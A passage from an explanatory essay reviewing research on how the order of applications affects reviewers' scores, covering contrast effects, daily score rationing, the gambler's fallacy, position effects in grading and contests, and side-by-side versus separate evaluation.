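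Radbruch and Schiprowski tested this version on their interview data. It predicted small assimilation effects between similar candidates that did not appear, and it fitted slightly worse overall. They suggest that interviewers notice even small differences because they are trying to tell candidates apart. Assimilation may be more common where the task doesn't reward telling people apart.

It probably also matters whose performance the reviewer saw before. Most of the numbers in the previous section, such as a colleague's mark or a first-round score, were about the same applicant, so she could treat them as information about that person, and her score moved towards them. She learns little about this applicant from seeing a different one, and is more likely to use the other applicant as a standard for comparison. An earlier performance by the same person falls between these two cases. *Effects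 of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance*, which reports experiments with recorded lectures by one lecturer, begins by noting strong support for both assimilation and contrast in that situation. Reviewers at a foundation that lets people reapply are in the same position when they remember last year's application, so the foundation can't assume that a weak first attempt will make the second look better.

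## Do reviewers ration their high scores?

A high score can hurt the next applicant even if the reviewer never compares the two people. A reviewer who has just given three 9s may hesitate over a fourth because four in one morning seems like too many. She may want to balance each day's scores, believe a weaker applicant is due, or feel she has been generous enough. Each of these would make a high score less likely after other high scores. The contrast effect would too, so we can't identify the cause from that pattern alone.

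### Keeping each day balanced

Narrow bracketing means balancing scores within a small subset, such as one day's interviews, instead of across the whole pool. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, looked for it in ten years of admission interviews at an American business school. They dropped faulty records and interviews by former students, which left 9,323 interviews by 31 admissions office interviewers. An interviewer saw 4.5 applicants a day on average and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5.

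The researchers predicted each score from the average score the same interviewer had already given that day, holding constant the interviewer, the month, the applicant's background and the score for the written application. When that average was one point higher, the next applicant scored about 0.1 points lower. The average had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, and a difference of that size lowered the next score by about 0.075 points.

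To make up the loss, an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the business school entrance test, or 23 more months of work experience. The 30 points seem large partly because the GMAT had little influence on interview scores, with an extra 100 points raising a score by only 0.25.

The effect was about as strong in the other direction, so interviewers rationed low scores too. Of the 18 interviewers with enough interviews to analyse alone, 17 showed the pattern, and it was statistically significant for eight. Short runs of scores can produce a spurious negative link, so Simonsohn and Gino also shuffled each interviewer's interviews across days 100 times. The link averaged −0.002 in the shuffled data, compared with −0.088 in the real data. Applicants who came after a high-scoring group also had normal GMAT scores and work experience, so the timetable probably didn't alternate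 strong and weak applicants.

Simonsohn and Gino suggest three reasons interviewers might do this. They may expect a handful of applicants to resemble the whole pool, apply a yearly target to each day because a daily target is easier to track, or worry that a supervisor would find five high scores in a day suspicious.

One caveat about the data is that a Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors (2023), a project in which Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers, Simonsohn states that the admissions office gave the records for this paper to Gino, who sent them to Simonsohn in ten email attachments. All but one of the files had a last-edit time that matched their creation time, and the remaining file was last edited 14 minutes after its creation. Web searches confirmed that many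 of the people in the records had attended the school.

The school can no longer open the old records, and the former employee who supplied them had not replied to Simonsohn. In September 2023 Simonsohn believed that nobody had tampered with the data, but he called his assessment partial. He noted that faking the result would have been difficult but far from impossible. The finding therefore deserves more weight where other data agree with it.

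### Expecting the next one to be different

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely. Chen and colleagues adapted a model by the economist Matthew Rabin to show how this belief could affect a reviewer's decisions. The reviewer acts as if she were drawing applicants from an urn of N balls, a fixed share of them strong, without putting any back. She therefore believes that each strong applicant she sees leaves fewer for later. The urn refills after every third draw, and a larger urn makes her behave more like someone who understands chance.

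Suppose N is 10 and the reviewer believes four of the ten are strong. After a yes, she thinks three of the remaining nine are strong (33%), and after a no, she thinks four of the nine are (44%). If applicants come in random order from a large pool, though, the chance that the next one is strong is 40% either way.

She then reads the file and updates this expectation by Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all files show correctly whether the applicant is strong, and the other half look promising 40% of the time regardless of the applicant's strength. A strong applicant's file then looks promising 70% of the time and a weak applicant's 20% of the time, so a promising file multiplies the odds that the applicant is strong by 3.5. If nine files in ten are accurate, a promising file multiplies those odds by 23.5. The table shows how sure she is that an applicant with a promising file is strong.

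| Her latest decisions | Chance she expects before reading | After a promising file, if half of files are reliable | After a promising file, if nine in ten are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| One no | 44% | 74% | 95% |
| One yes | 33% | 64% | 92% |
| Two noes | 50% | 78% | 96% |
| Two yeses | 25% | 54% | 89% |

The answer in the first row is correct for every row. If she accepts anyone she thinks is at least two-thirds likely to be strong, she will accept the same unclear file after a no and reject it after a yes. She will accept a clearly strong file either way. The model therefore predicts a stronger effect after a streak, a weaker one when the evidence is clear, and a stronger one among people who say yes about half the time than among those who almost always or almost never do.

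Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on three groups of professionals, including baseball umpires. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it passed through a fixed zone and a ball if it didn't. Cameras record where each pitch went.

| | Asylum judges | Loan officers | Baseball umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions analysed | 150,357 | 7,640 | About 1.5 million |
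| Change in the chance of a yes (or strike) after a yes | −0.5 points | −8 points when pay did not depend on accuracy, about 0 when it did | −0.9 points |
| Change in a narrower group | −3.3 points for the same type of case on the same day, leaving out judges with very low or very high grant rates | −23 points for officers who approve 30% to 70% of loans, when pay did not depend on accuracy | −1.5 points for two calls in a row with no swing between them |

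The 3.3-point effect for judges comes from cases where the judge granted asylum to between 20% and 80% of similar applicants. Judges outside that range decide nearly every case the same way, so the previous case can hardly affect them. The large figures in the last row apply only to people and cases where there is room for doubt, and the average effect across all decisions is much smaller.

The other predictions mostly held. Umpires' calls depended ten to fifteen times more on the previous call when a pitch was close to the edge of the zone than when it was obvious. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials. They were 3.7 points less likely after a denial followed by a grant, although the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

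The loan experiment had a flaw that could have produced the effect without any bias. Most sessions contained six loans, exactly four of them good. The next loan had a 60% chance (3/5) of being good after a good loan and an 80% chance (4/5) after a bad one, so an officer who worked this out would have been right to expect reversals. But nobody told the officers about this pattern, and those who earned more for accuracy, and so had the strongest reason to work it out, showed almost no effect.

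### When rationing makes sense

The urn would accurately describe a reviewer with a fixed number of places to fill. If a foundation has 40 places for 200 applicants, accepting the first applicant leaves 39 places for 199 people, or 19.6%, and rejecting the first leaves 40 for 199, or 20.1%. This quota therefore justifies a gap of only half a percentage point early in the pile. If the reviewer treats each group of ten files as a separate pile with two places, the rates are 11% and 22%, the same 11-point gap as in the ten-ball urn.

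A reviewer who tries to pass a set number of files in each small group can make the same decisions as one who wrongly believes that a strong file is less likely to follow another strong file. If a reviewer passes a fixed number of every N files and they arrive in random order, a file's chance of passing is on average 1/(N − 1) lower after a pass than after a fail, so the effect is larger when the group she has in mind is smaller. A reviewer who passes everyone with an 8 or more has no quota and so no reason to ration high scores.

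None of the three professions in the study had a formal quota either, but people can set one for themselves. If they did, the number of recent yeses should matter but not their order. Among the asylum judges, a denial followed by a grant lowered the chance of another grant by 3.7 percentage points, while a grant followed by a denial lowered it by only 0.8 (p = 0.05 for the difference). Both sequences contain one grant, so a simple quota doesn't explain the judges' behaviour.

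### Having been generous enough

Reviewers may also become stricter after being lenient with someone. Vives, Fernandez-Navia and colleagues (2021), in *Lenience breeds strictness*, call this the generosity-erosion effect. They took the idea from experiments in which one person decides how much money to share with another and shares less in later rounds.

The researchers studied an oral exam for permanent teaching jobs in Catalonia. The five members of a board each graded the candidate from 0 to 10, and an average of 5.00 was enough to pass. Exactly 5.00 was the most common result, and the researchers treated it as a sign that the board had given a weak candidate the benefit of the doubt. The boards examined candidates in alphabetical order of surname, starting from Y, a letter picked by lottery.

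For each earlier candidate that day who got exactly 5.00, the next candidate's chance of passing fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 9.2). Since 62% of candidates passed, that is a relative drop of 7.7%. Neither the previous candidate's result (pass or fail) nor the share of the day's earlier candidates who had passed made a significant difference when the researchers analyzed all three measures together.

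This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The full data set has 11,281 candidates, but the main analysis covers only the fifth and later exams of each day, and fewer than 500 of those candidates came after a 5.00. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, though the result held under several other definitions of the variables and disappeared when they shuffled the order. Counting the 5.00s given later in the day would be a useful further check, since a favour can't affect someone who has already been graded.

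Vives and colleagues then preregistered the same analysis for 3,171 candidates to become judges in Spain, 65% of whom failed. They found no significant effect of earlier borderline passes, and suggest that boards that fail most people feel less guilt about it and so are not generous to begin with. But the estimate was a drop of 2.6 points, with an interval from a drop of 7.0 to a rise of 1.8. That interval includes the 4.8-point drop found among teachers, so the effect may have been the same size in both exams.

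The judges' exam gave some support to narrow bracketing instead. When the share of earlier candidates who had passed was one standard deviation higher, the next candidate's chance of passing was about 4 percentage points lower (p = 0.07). The session lasted about three days, so the boards would have been balancing their decisions over more than one day.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict strong effects under different conditions. The contrast column follows the memory model from the previous section, in which reviewers judge each candidate against recent and similar ones.

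| What to check | Balancing a day or a quota | Gambler's fallacy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the recent yeses | Makes no difference | Latest decision matters most | Latest candidate matters most |
| Two yeses in a row instead of one | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger only if both candidates set the standard |
| Scores for single qualities | Little effect | Little effect | Clear effect, mainly within the same quality |
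| Later in the day | Stronger | No clear change | Weaker |
| Similar neighbours | No difference | No difference, unless she has a separate urn for each type | Stronger |
| Quality of the last candidate, given the decision | No difference | No difference in the simple version | Matters |

The previous case matters more when it resembles the current one, which favours contrast as the explanation. Asylum judges were about 6 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant to someone of the same nationality, and about 2 points less likely after a grant to someone of another nationality. In the German interviews, the previous candidate also mattered more when the two candidates were alike. The gambler's fallacy can explain this only if reviewers expect reversals separately within each group. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with the German finding that the previous candidate mattered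 less when the one before that was more similar to the current candidate.

The evidence from streaks is mixed. Umpires reacted more to two strikes in a row than to one, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. At the business school, the day's average had about twice as much influence after a set of identical scores as after varied ones, but there were too few data to distinguish that difference from chance. In the German data, two yeses in a row reduced the next candidate's chances no more than a single yes did.

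The most direct test is whether the previous candidate's quality affects the next decision when the previous decision is held constant. Under a simple gambler's fallacy, a bare yes and an enthusiastic yes should have the same effect. Chen and colleagues found no reliable effect of quality beyond the decision among judges and loan officers, but the German data did show one. The results may differ because of how quality was measured, since a poor measure can hide a real effect. For the asylum cases, Chen and colleagues had to predict quality from recorded characteristics, while two other assessors rated each German candidate.

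Chen and colleagues called contrast effects an unlikely explanation in their 2014 draft, but in the 2016 version they accept that they can't rule them out. They point out that contrast effects and the gambler's fallacy differ mainly in timing. Under the gambler's fallacy, the reviewer expects a weaker applicant before she opens the next file, while a contrast effect arises only once she has read it. We can't tell the two apart from reviewers' decisions, but an experiment could do so by asking reviewers to guess the next applicant's score before they see the file.

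The effects of experience and incentives are weaker evidence about the cause. After granting asylum, judges with less than eight years on the job were 4.8 percentage points less likely to grant it in the next case, compared with 1.6 points for more experienced judges. Individual judges also improved over time. Paying loan officers for accuracy removed most of the effect, and officers who spent longer on a file showed less of it. Any of the explanations could produce these results, because people who get more information from a file rely less on what they had in mind beforehand.

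The German interviewers did not improve with experience, but the most experienced group included anyone with about 36 earlier interviews, while an asylum judge decides many hundreds of cases. Practice may help only after many cases, and a scholarship reviewer who reads one pile a year will take a long time to reach that many.

### Why the business school and the German interviews disagree

The business school and German results conflict on two predictions. The effect grew through the day at the business school but shrank through the sequence in Germany. It appeared in scores for single qualities in Germany, but not clearly at the business school.

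The first conflict arises partly because the researchers measured different things. The German estimates describe the influence of the previous candidate alone. Simonsohn and Gino measured the influence of the average of the day's earlier scores, which includes more people as the day goes on. Raising one of three earlier scores by a point raises their average by only a third of a point, so the influence of each earlier score is the influence of the average divided by the number of earlier scores.

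| Interview of the day | Effect of a one-point higher average so far | Earlier scores in the average | Effect of one point on one earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −0.03 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Third | −0.08 | 2 | −0.04 |
| Fourth | −0.10 | 3 | −0.03 |

The influence of a single earlier score hardly changed, as one would expect if an interviewer keeps a rough running total and lowers the next score slightly for every point she has already given.

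The difference between the two studies is harder to explain at the second interview of the day, because the average then covers only one earlier candidate and the studies measure nearly the same thing. In Germany, a yes for the first candidate cut the second's chance of a yes by 10 to 15 percentage points. At the business school, a one-point higher score for the first candidate lowered the second's score by only 0.03 points. If contrast were equally strong in both places, it should have shown up in the business school's second interviews.

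The business school's interviewers worked for the admissions office and saw applicants year after year, so they may have had a firmer idea of what a 4 looked like. The foundation's interviewers typically came once every year or two and had to base their standard on the people they were interviewing. This can't fully explain the difference, because the consultants interviewed regularly and showed the strongest effect.

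Mood may also have hidden some contrast at the business school. An interviewer who feels generous one day scores everyone a little higher, which offsets any tendency for the day's scores to alternate. Simonsohn and Gino used the interviewer's own earlier scores, which include the effect of that mood, while the German researchers also measured the previous candidate's quality with other people's ratings, which that mood doesn't affect.

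Statistical precision partly explains the conflicting findings on single qualities. Business school interviewers rated applicants on communication, drive, teamwork, accomplishment and interest in the school. Simonsohn and Gino argue that contrast should be clearest in these ratings, because an eloquent applicant makes an inarticulate one stand out, while nobody tries to balance their communication scores. None of the five ratings depended significantly on the day's earlier ratings of the same quality.

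The result for communication is convincing because the estimate was −0.009, with a margin of error that excludes an effect as large as the −0.088 for the overall score. But the estimate for the average of all five ratings was −0.051, with an interval from about −0.13 to +0.03, which includes −0.088. In the German consulting interviews, the previous candidate's analytical ability lowered the next candidate's analytical score nearly three times as much as the previous candidate's social skills did. The matching result for social skills was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

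The two kinds of effect can also occur together. The whole weekend's batch and the previous candidate influenced the German foundation's interviewers about equally. Business school interviewers may have balanced their scores within a batch without much contrast, while the asylum judges, who reacted to the latest case and to similar ones, may have shown mostly contrast.

How reviewers balance their scores across a pile of written files depends most on the size of the group they have in mind. One day's files are an obvious group, but Simonsohn and Gino suggest that people who judge dozens of cases in a row may also form groups mentally as they go. If so, a reviewer who reads 200 files in one long stretch could still hold back a 9 because the last few applicants got one.

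## Does an application's place in the pile matter?

An application's score can also depend on whether the reviewer reads it first, in the middle or last, regardless of the applications around it. Psychologists call this a serial position effect. University graders tend to give later work lower marks, while contest judges tend to score later performers higher.

### Later coursework gets lower marks

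Canvas, a system that many universities use to collect and mark coursework, shows graders submissions in alphabetical order of surname by default. Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, collected about 30 million marks given by people rather than software at the University of Michigan between 2014 and 2022. Their main analysis covers about 4.4 million of these, from graders who each had 5 to 60 submissions to mark, and controls for the grader and the student's background and earlier grades.

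The table compares later submissions with the first ten that a grader marked. The middle columns give the change in marks in standard deviations.

| Place in the grader's queue | All submissions | Graders who didn't follow the alphabet | Extra requests for a new mark, per 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.6 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | 1.5 |
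| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | 2.3 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | 3.2 |

A drop of 0.21 standard deviations matters most for applicants near a cut-off. In the earlier example of scholarship scores, which had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would reduce the share of applicants who score 8 or higher from about 9% to about 6%.

Graders' comments also became more negative and less polite, even among submissions with the same mark. Pei and colleagues take the extra complaints as a sign that later grading was less accurate, but they ordered submissions by the last time the grader changed the mark. If a student complained and got a new mark, the submission moved towards the end of the queue, so complaints would be more common there even if the grading was equally good throughout.

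The order of marking wasn't truly random either. Graders who skip around may leave weak or confusing work until last, and some students hand in poor work late. When the researchers left out the last tenth of submissions to arrive, the drop for places 51–60 shrank from 0.21 to 0.18.

Surnames provide a better test, because a grader who follows the alphabet doesn't choose whose work comes last. Compared with students whose graders ignored the alphabet, those with surnames from A to E gained about 0.016 standard deviations, and those from U to Z lost about 0.017. These figures come from the draft's regression table; the text gives 0.16 and 0.15, which seems to be a decimal error. Multiplying the first table's penalties by how often each group landed in each part of the queue gives a gap of about 0.04 between the two groups, which is close to the regression table's 0.033 and far from the text's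 0.31.

In *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), a news release from the university's School of Information (UMSI), the researchers described the gap as 0.6 points out of 100, half of it a gain for early surnames and half a loss for late ones. This fits the smaller figures if marks have a standard deviation of about 18 points, whereas the larger figures would require a standard deviation of only 2. The paper was then under review at *Management Science*, which later asked for revisions.

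About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and for their students the gap reversed. This is good evidence that the order of marking causes the gap, since any real difference between students with early and late surnames would not have reversed. Earlier, smaller studies of grading had found no clear link between order and marks.

A gap of 0.6 points is small for one assignment, but alphabetical order puts the same students last every time. MindShift's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades in College* reports that Canvas added an option to shuffle submissions in May 2024 but kept alphabetical order as the default.

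### Later performers score higher

Song contests are useful for studying order effects because some draw the performing order by lot. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, analysed 576 performances from 2005 to 2016 at New Wave, a contest for young pop singers where judges hold up a score straight after each song. Singing last instead of first raised a contestant's expected rank by about 19% of the field, or nearly three places out of 16. The effect was similar on all three days, and it remained when the researchers left out everyone who sang first.

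They also looked at Eurovision finals from 2009 to 2012, when organisers still drew the order by lot. Later songs did better with television viewers (a correlation of 0.21) and somewhat better with professional juries (0.14), although the jury result could be due to chance. The 101 songs are too few to show whether the professionals were less affected than the public.

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that later performers received higher ratings at Eurovision, whether people scored each song immediately or waited until the end. The same was true at World and European figure skating contests. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite an estimate that performing one place later improves a skater's rank by about 2% of the field.

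Some of this advantage may reflect better performances. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya point out that later singers can watch the earlier ones and may try harder as a result. Applicants can't do this, because they finish their files before anyone reads the first one.

### Cautious scores at the start

A reviewer who has read one file can't know whether it is among the best in the pile. Wang and Pananjady model a judge who bases each score on a candidate's position, t, and on its rank, r, among the candidates so far, counting from the worst. The best of the first five candidates has t = 5 and r = 5. If the order is random and the judge knows nothing else about the pool, her best estimate of the share of the pool that this candidate beats is

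r / (t + 1).

The first applicant always gets 1/2, however good they are. The best of the first two gets 2/3, and the best of the first ten gets 10/11, or 91%. If a reviewer used this rule and passed only applicants she placed in the top fifth, she couldn't pass any of the first three, because even the best of three gets only 3/4, and the top fifth starts at 4/5.

An applicant who is better than 90% of the pool will on average beat 90% of earlier applicants, so r averages 1 + 0.9(t − 1). The same calculation works for weaker applicants. The table shows the average estimates.

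| Position in the pile | Better than 90% of the pool | Better than 50% | Better than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| 5th | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| 20th | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| 100th | 89% | 50% | 11% |

Going early therefore hurts strong applicants and helps weak ones, even if the reviewer makes the best use of what she has seen. In Wang and Pananjady's online experiment, 240 raters bunched their early scores together. The best item scored higher when it came later, and the worst scored lower. A reviewer who already knows what applicants are usually like should show less of this effect, unless this year's pool is different.

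Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, explain the same pattern with a process they call calibration. Judges have to work out which performances deserve which scores, and until they have done so, they avoid extreme scores so that they can still score later performances higher or lower. A professor who gives the first student a B can give a higher grade if the next one is much better, which she couldn't do after giving an A.

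In two of their experiments, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of real oral exams in sets of six. Good exams got an A 11.5% of the time when they came fifth and never when they came first. Poor exams failed 30.6% of the time when they came fifth and 22.4% when they came first. The professors showed this pattern even though they had run such exams themselves and presumably knew the usual range.

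Another experiment tested whether judges are cautious because they expect more candidates. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (2012), 41 judges rated the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 who expected to rate only that one, 12 chose "bad" or "good". Of the 20 who expected to rate eight, only 5 did. Both groups had the same information, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. The result favours the idea that judges were saving extreme ratings for later performances, but with so few judges it is barely distinguishable from chance.

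Football referees also give fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes of a match. That could reflect calmer play, so Unkelbach and Memmert describe an experiment in which referees judged ten recorded fouls. Experts had chosen fouls that deserved a card about half the time. Referees who saw them in match order gave a card 36% of the time, compared with 47% for referees who judged them as separate scenes in random order.

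Calibration can't fully explain the results from Eurovision. People who score at the end have already heard every song, so they should have no reason to withhold high scores from the early ones, yet later songs still did better. One alternative is that people compare each new song with the earlier ones and focus mostly on what is distinctive about the new one. In a contest between good singers, most of those distinctive features are strengths, which would favour later singers.

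### Do tired reviewers say no?

The best-known evidence for fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported on 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two food breaks a day. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a break. They suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then made the easier choice of refusing.

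Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected the same year that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation, but other differences between early and late cases could still explain it.

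In 2016 Glöckner used simulations to show that time management could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings. These rulings took longer than refusals, about 7 minutes compared with 5, so a judge who can guess how long a case will take may avoid starting a long one just before a break.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 40% of cases deserve parole, a grant takes 7 minutes and a refusal 5, and the judge stops when the next case won't fit into a 30-minute session. She always has time for four cases. She reaches a sixth only if all six are refusals, since a single grant would bring the total to 32 minutes. The grant rate is 40% for the first four cases, 28% for the fifth and zero for the sixth, even though fatigue doesn't affect her decisions.

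Refusals clustered before breaks in the Israeli records, but the records can't show how much of that clustering came from fatigue. The drop in the approval rate from 65% to nearly zero is certainly a poor estimate of fatigue's effect, because reviewers can create the same pattern by saving complicated applications for after lunch.

Other legal decisions show the opposite trend. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues found that decisions grew more lenient later in the sequence. Breaks didn't reset the trend, though they should have if tiredness caused it. The researchers suggest that people who decide many cases want to be consistent, or at least to appear consistent.

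Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, studied five senior managers at a professional services firm who met in long meetings to decide together which research and development (R&D) projects to fund. The analysis covers 588 decisions over 16 meeting days. The order of the projects didn't depend on their quality.

A project's position made no clear difference on its own. But projects that came after a funded one received a 23% smaller share of the money they asked for, and near the end of a meeting the reduction was 55%. Criscuolo and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to fatigue, which they think makes people rely more on their latest decision.

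Their estimates don't suggest that the panel became stricter as it tired. After a funded project, the next one's prospects were about the same early and late in the meeting. After a rejected project, the next one did better late in the meeting, which widened the gap. Something other than fatigue could also have caused this, because the panel's secretary grouped projects alphabetically by field, so the projects at the end of a meeting came from different fields than those at the start.

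### Why the direction varies

Caution about extreme scores can raise or lower the average score, depending on who is in the pool. In the table of estimates, applicants of middling quality get 50% wherever they are in the pile, and strong applicants lose as much by coming early as weak ones gain. But the performers in a contest final are mostly good. If judges score them on a scale that also covers mediocre performers, nearly all of them lose by going early, so scores rise through the contest.

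Coursework grading could instead favour whoever comes first, because a grader who takes marks off for mistakes may hesitate to deduct many until she knows how common a mistake is. She may also get better at spotting mistakes as she goes, or become impatient. MindShift also mentions that graders may ration high marks. The Canvas records can't separate these explanations, and it isn't clear whether the early marks or the late ones are closer to what the work deserved.

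Sometimes the order depends on quality, which can look like a position effect. Gymnastics coaches put their best performer last because they expect judges to give higher scores then. At the parole hearings, the prisoners with the weakest chances often came last.

If scholarship applicants have already passed a first round, most of them are strong, and the reviewer's caution may lower the scores of those she reads first, as in contests. Those she reads later may get lower scores because her marking drifts, as it does in coursework grading. The Canvas analysis stops at 60 submissions, where marks were falling by about 0.004 standard deviations per submission. If that continued, the 200th applicant would score about 0.8 standard deviations lower than the first, or more than a point on the scholarship scale. But a reviewer will usually spread 200 files over several days, and if a night's rest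 resets the drift, the applicants she reads last each day would lose much less than that.

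## When does comparing applications side by side improve judgement?

Reviewers who read applications one at a time still compare them, often with the one they just read. They could instead deliberately compare several side by side. Psychologists call judging options one at a time separate evaluation and judging them together joint evaluation. People's preference between two options sometimes reverses depending on which method they use.

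### Facts that mean little on their own

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to write in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs in the last two years. The other had a 3.0 and had written 70. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with high grades offered a clearly higher salary. Students who saw both offered slightly more to the experienced one. That gap could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between the two conditions was highly significant.

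Hsee's explanation is that some facts are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could tell whether 10 KY programs was a lot. When asked to rate how clear an idea they had of each, from 1 to 4, they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. When they saw only one candidate, they relied on the grades. A scholarship reviewer has the same trouble judging 300 hours of volunteering or an unfamiliar prize.

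A reviewer doesn't necessarily need a second applicant to judge a figure that is hard to evaluate on its own. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% instead of 0.01%) but held 5 discs instead of 20. Students who saw one player offered more for the 20-disc model, while those who saw both leaned towards the better sound. Hsee then told other students that most players range from 0.002% to 0.012%, and they offered more for the better sound whether they saw one player or two. So a reviewer who knows that volunteering in the applicant pool ranges from 20 to 400 hours can judge 300 hours without a comparison. Knowing the range is more useful than seeing one other application, which would show her who volunteered more but not whether either applicant volunteered a lot.

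Reviewers who judge applications separately can penalise an applicant for adding something good. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinner set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Similarly, an applicant who lists three strong prizes and two minor ones may look worse than if she had listed only the three, unless the reviewer compares her with someone who has only three strong prizes.

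### A second candidate and a stereotype

Reviewers who can't tell how good a score is may rely on a stereotype. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), tested whether seeing a second candidate helps. Some participants did two rounds of either sums or word-search puzzles. Others, playing employers, saw each candidate's sex and first-round score, and earned a dollar for every correct answer the person they chose gave in the second round. Instead of choosing a candidate they had been shown, they could take someone at random from the pool, which they knew had averaged 10 in the first round.

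Every candidate had scored 10 or 9. Employers in separate evaluation saw one of them, and employers in joint evaluation saw a man and a woman, one with a 10 and the other with a 9. Men and women performed about equally well on both tasks, but many people expect men to be better at sums. These are the choices for the sums:

| | Chose the man who scored 9 | Chose the woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
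| Saw only that candidate | 65% | 44% |
| Saw both | 3% | 57% |

For the word puzzles, employers who saw one candidate favoured women instead. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed more than 70 experiments with invented applicants and found that the direction of the bias in real hiring also depended on the occupation.

The percentages in the table come from small groups, with about 25 employers for each candidate seen alone and about 30 for each pair. Across both tasks, belonging to the favoured sex raised a candidate's chances by 16.5 percentage points in separate evaluation and by 1 point in joint evaluation. But the difference between those effects was no longer statistically significant once Bohnet and colleagues allowed the effect of scores to differ between the two conditions. Scores clearly mattered more in joint evaluation, where 8% of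 employers chose a below-average performer, compared with about 51% in separate evaluation. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that comparison made employers attend to scores, but less convincingly that it made them ignore sex. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication.

Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations. Comparison may make people reason more carefully, or seeing a woman with a 10 next to a man with a 9 may count as evidence against the stereotype. In their model, employers predict a candidate's second-round score by combining the candidate's own score with the average they expect for that sex. They would then choose a woman who scored exactly the pool's average over a random draw only if they had come to expect women to do better than average. For the second explanation to hold, one pair of scores would have to reverse the stereotype rather than just weaken it, which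 is a lot to expect. More likely, employers started paying attention to the score once they could see it was the higher of the two, or they disliked the risk of a random draw.

The employers also seem to have favoured one sex because they misjudged how candidates would perform, not because they disliked choosing women or men. In a control experiment, 110 employers saw a single candidate's second-round score, so they knew exactly what they would earn by choosing that candidate. They chose candidates of the favoured sex 46% of the time and candidates of the other sex 43% of the time.

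No pair in the main experiment had equal scores, so the experiment can't show how side-by-side comparison affects judgements of tied applications, which are common near a scholarship cut-off. In the résumé-screening experiment described earlier, people compared well-matched candidates side by side and mostly followed the software's suggestions.

### Choosing one person or several

A reviewer can also compare the people they have chosen with one another. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020), in *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, ran six preregistered experiments with 3,509 people. In a typical experiment, participants filled either one or all five of a technology company's vacancies. Both groups used joint evaluation, because everyone compared three candidates for each post, at least two of them men. The table gives the share of choices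 that went to women.

| Task | Made one choice | Made several choices |
|---|---|---|
| Technology jobs | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Leader of a team in a real business competition | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Technology jobs, control group in a later experiment | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| The same jobs, after reading that the company strongly values diversity | 36.5% | 37.1% |

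When Chang and colleagues swapped the sexes of all the candidates, people who made one choice picked fewer men. The effect therefore depends on the makeup of the group, not on women in particular. *The isolated choice effect* (Luo, Zhou and Song, 2022) reports a similar pattern for race in eight experiments.

It isn't clear that this corrects an error. In the first technology experiment the woman always had a moderate amount of experience, so choosing her could mean passing over a more experienced man. Choosing in sets helps if the foundation cares about a quality of the whole group, such as having scholars from many subjects or regions. A reviewer can't see that in a single file, and one who passes everyone with an 8 never considers it. The last row of the table suggests a simpler alternative, since a single sentence about the company's aims removed almost the whole gap. The sentence also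 raised the share of women chosen by people who made several choices, so it did more than make a group visible.

### Small differences that look large

Joint evaluation can lead people to give a fact too much weight, as well as to consider one they would otherwise neglect. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of poems they had written on campus. Some saw four sales figures together and rated how happy they would be with each on a scale from 1 to 9. Others saw and rated only one figure.

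| Copies sold | Average rating with all four in view | Average rating with only this one in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

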